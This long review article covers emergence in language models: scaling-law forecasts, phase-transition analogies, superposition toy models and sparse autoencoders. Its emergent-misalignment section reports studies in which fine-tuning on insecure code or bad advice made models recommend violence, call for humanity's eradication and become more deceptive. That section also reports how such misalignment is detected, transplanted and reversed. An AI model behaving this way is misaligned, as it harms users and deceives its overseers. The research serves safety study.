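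Performance can be hard to forecast even when it doesn't jump. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to predict, or jumped. The same benchmark could also look predictable in one study and erratic in another.

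Small models may also fail because nobody tuned them well. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. Someone who tries only a few settings at each size is therefore more likely to find a good one for a larger model, and the same pattern holds for random seeds. With 256 combinations of settings per size, even the smallest models fitted a scaling law for loss, although small errors still built up in long extrapolations.

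The most accurate forecasts so far predict when an ability will appear within a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds. The step at which the attention head that records the previous word formed predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head typically formed 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of training. But in an artificial language where that head was useful for other reasons, relying on it alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. A stricter rule that combined the head with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This method needs a known mechanism, so it can't be used to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

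### What the physics adds

In a magnet, temperature determines which phase the material is in, and the number of spins determines how sharp the change is. In the 2022 claim, model size corresponds to temperature. It can't also correspond to the number of spins, so a "phase transition" in the strict sense requires some other quantity that makes the rise in performance steeper as it grows. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, a longer answer only moves the rise to larger models, so answer length is not that quantity.

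*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) treats transformers as a type of magnet model and reports a critical size of about 7 billion weights. Wei and colleagues listed abilities that appear at sizes ranging from 40 million weights, for eight-digit addition with written working, to 540 billion, for word meanings, which is hard to reconcile with a single critical size. They also counted 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion weights but GPT-3 didn't with 175 billion.

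The two groups of training runs are a better candidate. A small physical system near a first-order transition is sometimes in one phase and sometimes in the other, and the odds shift gradually, as they did for the neurons in Rubin and colleagues' theory of grokking. In a larger system, the odds shift over a narrower range. An experimenter could test for this by, for example, making the addition problems longer and checking whether the share of successful runs then rises over a narrower range of model sizes, measured as a ratio. The bend that Du and colleagues found looks more like a continuous transition, with the score above chance corresponding to magnetization, but it would have to pass the same kind of test.

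*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes apparent jumps caused by scoring, transitions blurred by finite size, and the formation of a new mechanism. The attention experiments are good evidence of a new mechanism for repeated sequences. They don't show that its formation is a phase transition, and Howe's forecasts didn't depend on it being one. So far, physics has contributed a test that people would be unlikely to think of if they knew only that an ability had appeared suddenly.

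## Emergent misalignment as a sudden shift along one direction

Further training can also change a language model's behaviour abruptly. In 2025, Betley and coauthors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, without any mention of the security flaws in the data. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Models trained on secure answers to the same kind of request didn't do this. Betley and coauthors called the effect emergent misalignment, and experts they surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected.

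In their test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that, after training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, the later GPT-4.1 about 50%, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 4.7%.

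Two simplified pictures of emergent misalignment soon followed. In one, the change is a phase transition at a definite moment in fine-tuning. In the other, it is a shift along a single direction in activation space, so one number, the model's position along that direction, measures how misaligned it is.

### A misaligned model with one small part changed

Open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only rarely, and their answers were often incoherent. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and coauthors got a stronger effect by training on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, compared with 6% and 67% for the earlier insecure-code model. The effect appeared in all nine models they tried, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Tennant, Timm and colleagues also reproduced the effect in smaller open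 models using dangerous medical advice, in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*.

Critics objected that the new training data look much more like the test, since both consist of people asking for advice. Defenders replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from recommending a pyramid scheme. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B separately on every combination of three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, which gives both sides some support.

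Turner and coauthors also looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's own weights and trains a small addition to them. The smallest possible addition is a rank-1 adapter, which consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$. A layer that used to turn its input $x$ into $Wx$ now computes

$$Wx + s\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

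where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The product $a\cdot x$ sets how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and $b$ is the direction in which it pushes the result. For a layer that turns 14,000 numbers into 5,000, the matrix $W$ has 70 million entries, while the adapter has only 19,000.

A single rank-1 adapter in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, produced misalignment rates of 9.5%, 16% and 21.5% when trained on sports, medical and financial advice respectively. So a push in one direction at one layer is enough to make this model broadly misaligned. This doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works the same way, because a rank-1 adapter can only push in one direction, whatever the data. Later layers can also turn that one push into many different changes.

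### A sudden turn during training

With so few numbers to follow, Turner and coauthors could look for a moment when the adapter changed course. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the measure. Take one of the adapter's vectors at step $t$, and the same vector five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Turner and coauthors found a sharp peak in this measure, a spike in the size of the gradient, and a corresponding change in the model's behaviour. They called this a phase transition.

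A peak doesn't always mean a turn. Suppose each step has a steady part of length $\mu$, always in the same direction, and a random part of length $\sigma$. In thousands of dimensions the random parts are nearly perpendicular to everything else, so

$$c_t \approx -\frac{5\mu^2}{5\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the two parts are equally long, this is −0.83. If the steady part shrinks to a tenth of the random part, the value rises to −0.05, even though the vector is still heading the same way. A value near 0 can therefore mean that the adapter changed direction or that it slowed down until noise dominated its movement. A gradient spike at the same moment makes slowing down less likely, so it helps to look at both.

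A turn in one adapter, even if it is real, isn't a phase transition in the strict sense, because a phase transition must sharpen as some quantity, such as model size, grows. The nine models could be used to test this by checking whether the turn takes up a smaller share of training in larger models. The change in behaviour may also look more sudden than it is, because an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score falls below 30. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same objection about the scoring rules used to measure emergent abilities.

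A related problem arises at the model's output. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained five models to prefer one word to a near-synonym, such as "shame" to "guilt". In some sentences, their order parameter for this preference jumped within a single training step. They still saw jumps after freezing the vectors that represent words, so a rearrangement of those vectors couldn't be the cause. They attribute the jumps to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. With two candidate words, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its lead in score. As $z$ climbs steadily from −3 to 3, the probability goes from 5% to 95%. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation, since the internal state that produces the scores could still change abruptly. It does show that a model's answers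 can jump without any change in the arrangement of its word vectors, which people were inclined to see as the cause.

### Order parameters in plain English

Physicists know to measure magnetization in a magnet, but nobody knows in advance what to measure in a language model's answers. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids the choice by searching for abrupt changes in the whole distribution of a model's text as the training epoch, the randomness setting or a number in the prompt varies. In August 2025, Arnold and Lörch applied this approach to emergent misalignment and added order parameters written in plain English, for properties such as alignment or wordiness. A language model scores the answers on each property, and Arnold and Lörch then calculate how much of the total change in the answers each property accounts for.

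A made-up example shows how such a calculation can work.

| Kind of answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long and harmless | 80% | 30% |
| Short and harmless | 20% | 50% |
| Short and harmful | 0% | 20% |

One simple measure of the total change is half the sum of the differences, which is (50 + 30 + 20)/2 = 50 points. Harmfulness changes by 20 points, or 40% of the total, and length changes by 50 points, or 100%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers became both shorter and more harmful. Anyone who measured only harmfulness would call this a misalignment transition, although the main change was that the answers got shorter.

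The method can therefore show that a transition has been misnamed, if someone thinks of the right property and the scoring model judges it well. Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later in training than the gradient spike suggested, which weakens the link between the spike and the behaviour it was supposed to mark.

### The replication dispute

Rao and colleagues tested how easily a model becomes misaligned and recovers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They also ran the sequence starting with good advice. In their initial results, the misaligned model recovered within five training steps, or 40 examples, and then stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again.

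They then noticed that the good answers, which they had generated with GPT-4o, were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. They conclude that length largely explained the apparent rapid realignment. Their evidence is clearer on whether the recovery lasted than on how fast it happened, because they still describe a trend of realignment with matched lengths.

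Other studies also found that recovery is easy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good data, the misalignment rate fell close to zero for most combinations of subject and task, whatever had caused the misalignment. But the recovery may be incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), that models which pass the standard test after such treatment can still misbehave broadly when a prompt resembles the original harmful data. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate, and that this explains much of a disagreement about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment.

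Rao and colleagues used the same model, bad financial advice, test questions and score cutoffs as the original experiments. Their rank-1 adapter had a large scaling factor of 256 and a learning rate taken from earlier work. They added the good advice and the repeated cycles. The length problem came from the good advice, so it can't explain the transition Turner and coauthors reported when they trained on bad advice alone.

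The rotation measure gives reason to doubt that transition. Rao and colleagues found that it peaked at step 200 of the first phase, but in later phases it rose and fell in waves with no similar peak. The gradient spiked once, also at about step 200, and they call that spike spurious. They report that the rotation peak didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers.

That comparison is flawed because the rotation comes from the rank-1 adapter, while the behaviour comes from a different run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model and half the learning rate. Rao and colleagues also describe taking the adapters from attention layers, whereas Turner and coauthors put theirs in the feed-forward part of a layer. The peak at step 200 could even count as a partial replication. The missing peak in the last phase is also weak evidence if that run used the unmatched data, because the model then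 stayed aligned and its behaviour had no late change. The study does show that the signal isn't reliable enough to replace a test of behaviour. Measuring rotation and behaviour in the same run, over several random seeds, would be a fairer test of whether they change together.

The shift may also not happen at a single moment. *Emergent Misalignment: Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned traits throughout Model Training* closely tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on bad medical data. The model's tendency to make things up rose about 40 steps before its malicious behaviour did, so when the transition appears to happen depends on which trait researchers measure.

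### Moving the direction into another model

The single-direction hypothesis is easier to test by intervention. Researchers usually find a candidate direction by averaging a model's internal states over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned answers. In 2025, Soligo and coauthors did this for models trained on different kinds of bad advice and found that the directions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used another method and found several "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o, one of which had by far the clearest link to emergent misalignment, so the early evidence didn't all support a single direction.

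Drake and Eberstadt ran a stricter test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, extracted the direction, and added it to the internal states of models that shared only their pretraining with the fine-tuned one. One of these was the base model, which had never learned to follow instructions. If one of these models becomes misaligned, its own fine-tuning can't be the reason.

| Added to the recipient | Misaligned answers |
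|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55% |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.90% |
| Direction for sentiment, same length | 0.38% |
| Misalignment direction | 3.55% |

The direction produced 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, and a random direction produced 18. The sentiment direction is a more demanding control because, unlike most random directions, it represents a concept in the model. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the transplant with directions from three other training runs, the rate averaged 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth run had produced too few misaligned answers for them to find a direction. On 20 questions not used to find the direction, the rate was 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction.

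A direction can also be removed by subtracting each internal state's component along it. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate of misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. So the direction helps cause the misalignment in that model, but about half of it remained after the direction was removed.

### More than one direction

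In the same experiments, Drake and Eberstadt built a second direction in the ordinary instruction-following model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. It caused misalignment in all three recipient models they tried, although its cosine similarity with the original direction was only 0.35 to 0.55. In the ordinary model, it raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%, while the original direction at the same strength produced none in 800 answers.

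High cosines between directions can also be misleading. A model's internal states vary far more along some directions than others, and any two averages tend to differ along the high-variance directions. Suppose the states vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, and two misalignment directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98. Whitening corrects for this by dividing each coordinate by how much it normally varies. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In Drake and Eberstadt's models, whitening reduced the cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the highest cosine between directions from any two of their four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice. Directions from repeated runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain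 the low cosines between datasets.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar limit without whitening. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The two studies differ on how close the code and medical directions are, perhaps because they used different models and methods. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A defence based on one shared direction could therefore make some models more misaligned.

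Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. The weights may have learned to counteract the steering, which would push the model towards misalignment once the steering stopped, so the result may be less damaging to the single-direction account than it looks. A known defence does the opposite, adding an "evil" direction during training so that the weights don't need to learn it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that this reduced broad misalignment but also weakened the narrow behaviour that the training data taught, so the direction doesn't cleanly separate the two.

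### Same rate, different behaviour

If fine-tuning moved a model along one line, a single number would determine all of its bad behaviour. Two versions of the model with the same overall misalignment rate should then be about equally deceptive, equally abusive, and so on. Domingues and colleagues' EMERGE benchmark can be used to check this. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, leaving out test items on the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase, so a rise from 50% to 60% of answers counts as 0.2.

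The standard eight-question rate explained about 60% of the variation in these profiles. It predicted anti-human sentiment well but deception poorly. Across 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Resampling the test items for one model produced a difference of only 0.07.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many pairs involve two different base models, which the same shift could affect differently. Identical rates are also often both zero, and at zero the eight questions can't distinguish a model that hasn't shifted from one that has shifted a little. Averaging over the same eight base models gives a fairer comparison of datasets. In 21% of dataset pairs, the dataset with the higher standard rate had the smaller average change in behaviour. Training on incorrect financial advice, for instance, gave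 a slightly higher rate than training on sycophantic answers but less than half the overall change. Movement along one line could produce that result only if models responded to the datasets very unevenly. Each combination of base model and dataset also had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A single direction therefore works much like the first component in PCA. It captures a large part of the change but leaves out much of the deception, which rose in every model and is one of the behaviours most important for a safety test to detect.

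### Predicting the spread from the base model

Li and colleagues argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization, and that where it will spread can be predicted from the model before fine-tuning. They ran each starting model on the harmful training prompts and averaged its internal states. They then measured the cosine distance from that average to each of 822 ordinary user prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

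The correlation of 0.73 overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, which removes most of the noise. If the noise is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of only about 0.23 between individual prompts would become 0.73 in groups of 20. They also report the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In the advice datasets, open-endedness may explain some of the correlation, because nearby prompts tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Nearby prompts didn't tend to be open-ended for insecure code, but distance still predicted harmfulness.

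Changing the data gave better evidence. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, cut misalignment by about half on average. Rewriting insecure code as advice should have brought it closer to the test questions, but misalignment still fell, which suggests that similarity to the test isn't the whole explanation. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to a prompt, which could change the answers a great deal. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, but finding it requires fine-tuning the model first, so it can't serve as a forecast.

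Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a mechanism that would connect similarity with the directions. A model stores many features along overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. If fine-tuning moves the internal states a distance $\delta$ along one feature's direction, a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it rises by $0.3\,\delta$. A single push would then increase several harmful behaviours by different amounts, and a dataset that pushed in another direction would increase a different mixture of them.

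## The toy model of superposition

The idea that a model stores features along overlapping directions began as an explanation of why some neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an early example from an image classifier, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Some neurons do represent a single thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but polysemantic neurons seem to be the norm in large language models, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

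Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network stores as a direction in activation space. Only $m$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, where an active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active at once.

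Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer has room for both features, yet each neuron responds to both. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites a 2021 experiment in which the inputs that most activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activated a trained neuron. To show that superposition occurs, researchers needed a network whose features they knew in advance.

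### A narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves. An input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A matrix $W$ squeezes the input into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the same matrix turned on its side rebuilds it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

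ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ holds a learned offset for each feature. The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt input, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance $I_i$. The experimenter chooses how rare the features are and how important each one is.

Without the ReLU, this model does much the same as PCA. It keeps the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest. Elhage and colleagues adapted Saxe and colleagues' work on linear networks to explain why, and found that the loss behaves like

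$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls when the model represents a feature, and the second is the error from interference. In the linear model, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. The ReLU changes this by removing some of the interference. If two directions point partly away from each other, activating one feature pushes the readout of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct whenever the other feature is absent. A negative offset can remove small positive interference in the same way.

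### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension. Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$.

One option is to store the features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no offset. The hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the model rebuilds the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both answers are right. If both are active, say at 0.8 and 0.3, the model returns 0.5 and 0, so each answer is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. Two errors of that size, arising with probability $p^2$, give an expected loss of

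$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times p^2 = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, which is $p/2$. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing the dimension wins when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss from sharing | Loss from keeping one |
|---|---|---|
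| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

Shi and colleagues note that as the two features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The boundary also depends on importance. If the second feature is $I$ times as important as the first, the same calculation shows that sharing is better when $p$ is below $4I/(2+5I)$. A feature a tenth as important therefore has to be active less than 16% of the time to be represented. Elhage and colleagues drew the result as a phase diagram, with sparsity on one axis and the relative importance of the extra feature on the other. In one region the model leaves out the extra feature, in another the two features share the dimension, and in the third the extra feature is important enough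 to take the whole dimension. They trained ten models at each point of the diagram, and the results roughly matched the calculated regions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the change between regions a first-order phase change, because the loss curves of two solutions cross there. Unlike phase transitions in magnets, this change is sharp even in a tiny system, because the calculation uses only the best possible weights, however small their advantage over the second best.

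The boundaries may not all be sharp, though. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without the offsets, and published the result as a comment on the study. In parts of the diagram, the best weights changed smoothly from nearly leaving out a feature to full sharing. McGrath also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues hadn't considered, in which both features point the same way with weights of about $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the model returns their average for each. For equally important features, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as keeping one and outputting the mean of the other, so this arrangement gains nothing once the model has offsets. The smooth boundary matters more, because Elhage and colleagues had taken the sharp ones as grounds for hope that networks could be pushed into a phase with no superposition.

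### Pairs, pentagons and mixed neurons

The model has five features to store in two dimensions. If the features are always active, it keeps the two most important and stores them at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

For larger models, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

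$$D_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the features, including feature $i$ itself. In a pentagon of unit vectors, the sum is 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, although the researchers had expected a smooth spread. These values correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (twisted cubes). Electrons repelling each other on the surface of a sphere form several of the same arrangements. When one feature of a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and rearranged the remaining four into two opposite pairs. During training, features jumped from one arrangement to another, and the loss dropped when they did. Because of these jumps, Lakkapragada used copies of this model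 in an inconclusive test of singular learning theory.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of real networks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the work and gave them reason for caution, because the phase diagram looked quite different when other activation functions replaced the ReLU.

The model also doesn't address the original puzzle directly. Rotating all its hidden directions together doesn't change its output, so its individual hidden numbers have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore built another version with a ReLU in the hidden layer and trained it to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so without sharing neurons the network could handle only 20 features. With dense features, every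 neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, some neurons became polysemantic while others still served one feature, and with very rare features all of them were polysemantic. A network can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them. However, Shi and colleagues report a proof that for some families of tasks, computing the answers takes more width than storing them.

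Elhage and colleagues cite the image classifier InceptionV1 as evidence that real networks behave this way. It has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. This fits the toy model, but researchers knew it before the model existed, so it counts for less than a new prediction would. Elhage and colleagues also made a new prediction, that mixture-of-experts models should show less superposition because they run only some of their neurons on each input and so can have more neurons. Four years later, Shi and colleagues could find no direct test of this prediction.

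### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is how networks store features, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers might recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do so. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero on any given input. Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the $z_j$, or simply allows only a fixed number of them to be non-zero. The list of directions, called the dictionary, is commonly 16 to 64 times as long as the activation vector.

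*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early SAEs on small transformers found directions that respond to DNA sequences and to legal language. Other researchers then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also used an SAE to find the "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o.

Based on this record, some interpretability researchers argue that the toy model has been more productive than all of formal deep learning theory. It needed far less mathematics, and at least one leading laboratory uses SAE variants in production. Simon and colleagues, who are developing a formal theory, reply that such a theory should relate to interpretability as physics does to biology, and could one day give interpretability firmer foundations. Some of the credit given to the toy model also belongs to earlier work.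 Sparse coding, the method behind SAEs, dates from the 1990s, and Arora and coauthors used it in 2018 to split the vectors of ambiguous words into separate senses. The toy model added a reason to expect that ordinary training would produce representations for which sparse coding is the right tool.

### What the toy model took for granted

In the toy model, the experimenter writes the list of features before training starts. A real network comes with no such list, and the person who trains an SAE chooses how long the list will be. A longer list may split one feature into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that the general one fails to activate on some inputs where it should. Elhage and colleagues warned that nobody would know how many features to look for. Even with the right number, the directions an SAE finds would still depend on its random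 starting weights.

The toy model also assumes that every feature is a single direction, but the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample. An SAE can cover such a curve only in pieces, with separate directions for separate stretches, and its output doesn't show that the pieces belong together. Superposition requires only some features to be single directions, as Shi and colleagues point out, but an SAE can list everything in a network only if nearly all of them are.

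Finally, the toy model's activations contain only features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a standard SAE with about 160 active directions per input left roughly 15% of the variance unexplained. As with PCA, the share of variance doesn't show how much the unexplained part matters to the network. Replacing the activations of several layers with their reconstructions also makes the errors build up.

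### Testing SAEs against random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether SAEs find the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, got only 3 of its 3,200 features right, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a success. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, the others recovered 7–9%, and nearly all of these were the most common ones.

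The test was crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Interference on any readout has a typical size of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, compared with about 1 for a feature that is present. By chance, around 40 absent features would then look as strong as a present one. The same estimate for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 73,728, gives only about five such features. Real networks may therefore be easier than this test, if their features are anything like random directions. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency version could be solved, and explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had failed.

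For real language models, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In some of the restricted SAEs, the directions $d_j$ stayed fixed at random values or had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In others, the part that determines when each direction is active stayed fixed at random values.

| Test | Handicapped SAE | Ordinary SAE |
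|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions in words fit the directions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making a targeted edit to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These constraints limit the SAEs less than they seem to. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a direction that has "barely moved" can have learned a great deal. The versions with one part fixed could also train the other part. The result shows, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, that these four scores don't distinguish a good dictionary from a badly constrained one, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

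The practical record has been disappointing too. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks or failed to carry over from one task to another. Shi and colleagues are more positive. They report that recovered features are useful in particular settings for monitoring a concept, steering a model or editing it. They also describe related methods that try to overcome the limits of SAEs, including transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations, and methods that break up the weights. In 2026 an SAE is a good way to generate candidate features, but it still takes an intervention to find out whether the network uses a candidate, because a direction that is easy to describe may play no part in the model's behaviour.

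### Superposition and scaling laws

Other researchers have used the toy model to explain things it wasn't built for. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They made some features more common than others, with the $i$-th most common appearing with frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They adjusted weight decay to control the amount of superposition, using negative values to push every direction towards length 1.

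With little superposition, the model represents only the most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of those it drops. For $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls with the width $m$ as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between the features' directions. These average about $1/m$ when the directions are well spread, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for many different frequency patterns, and the loss fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

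Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the last matrix in the model, which turns the internal state into a score for every token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$.

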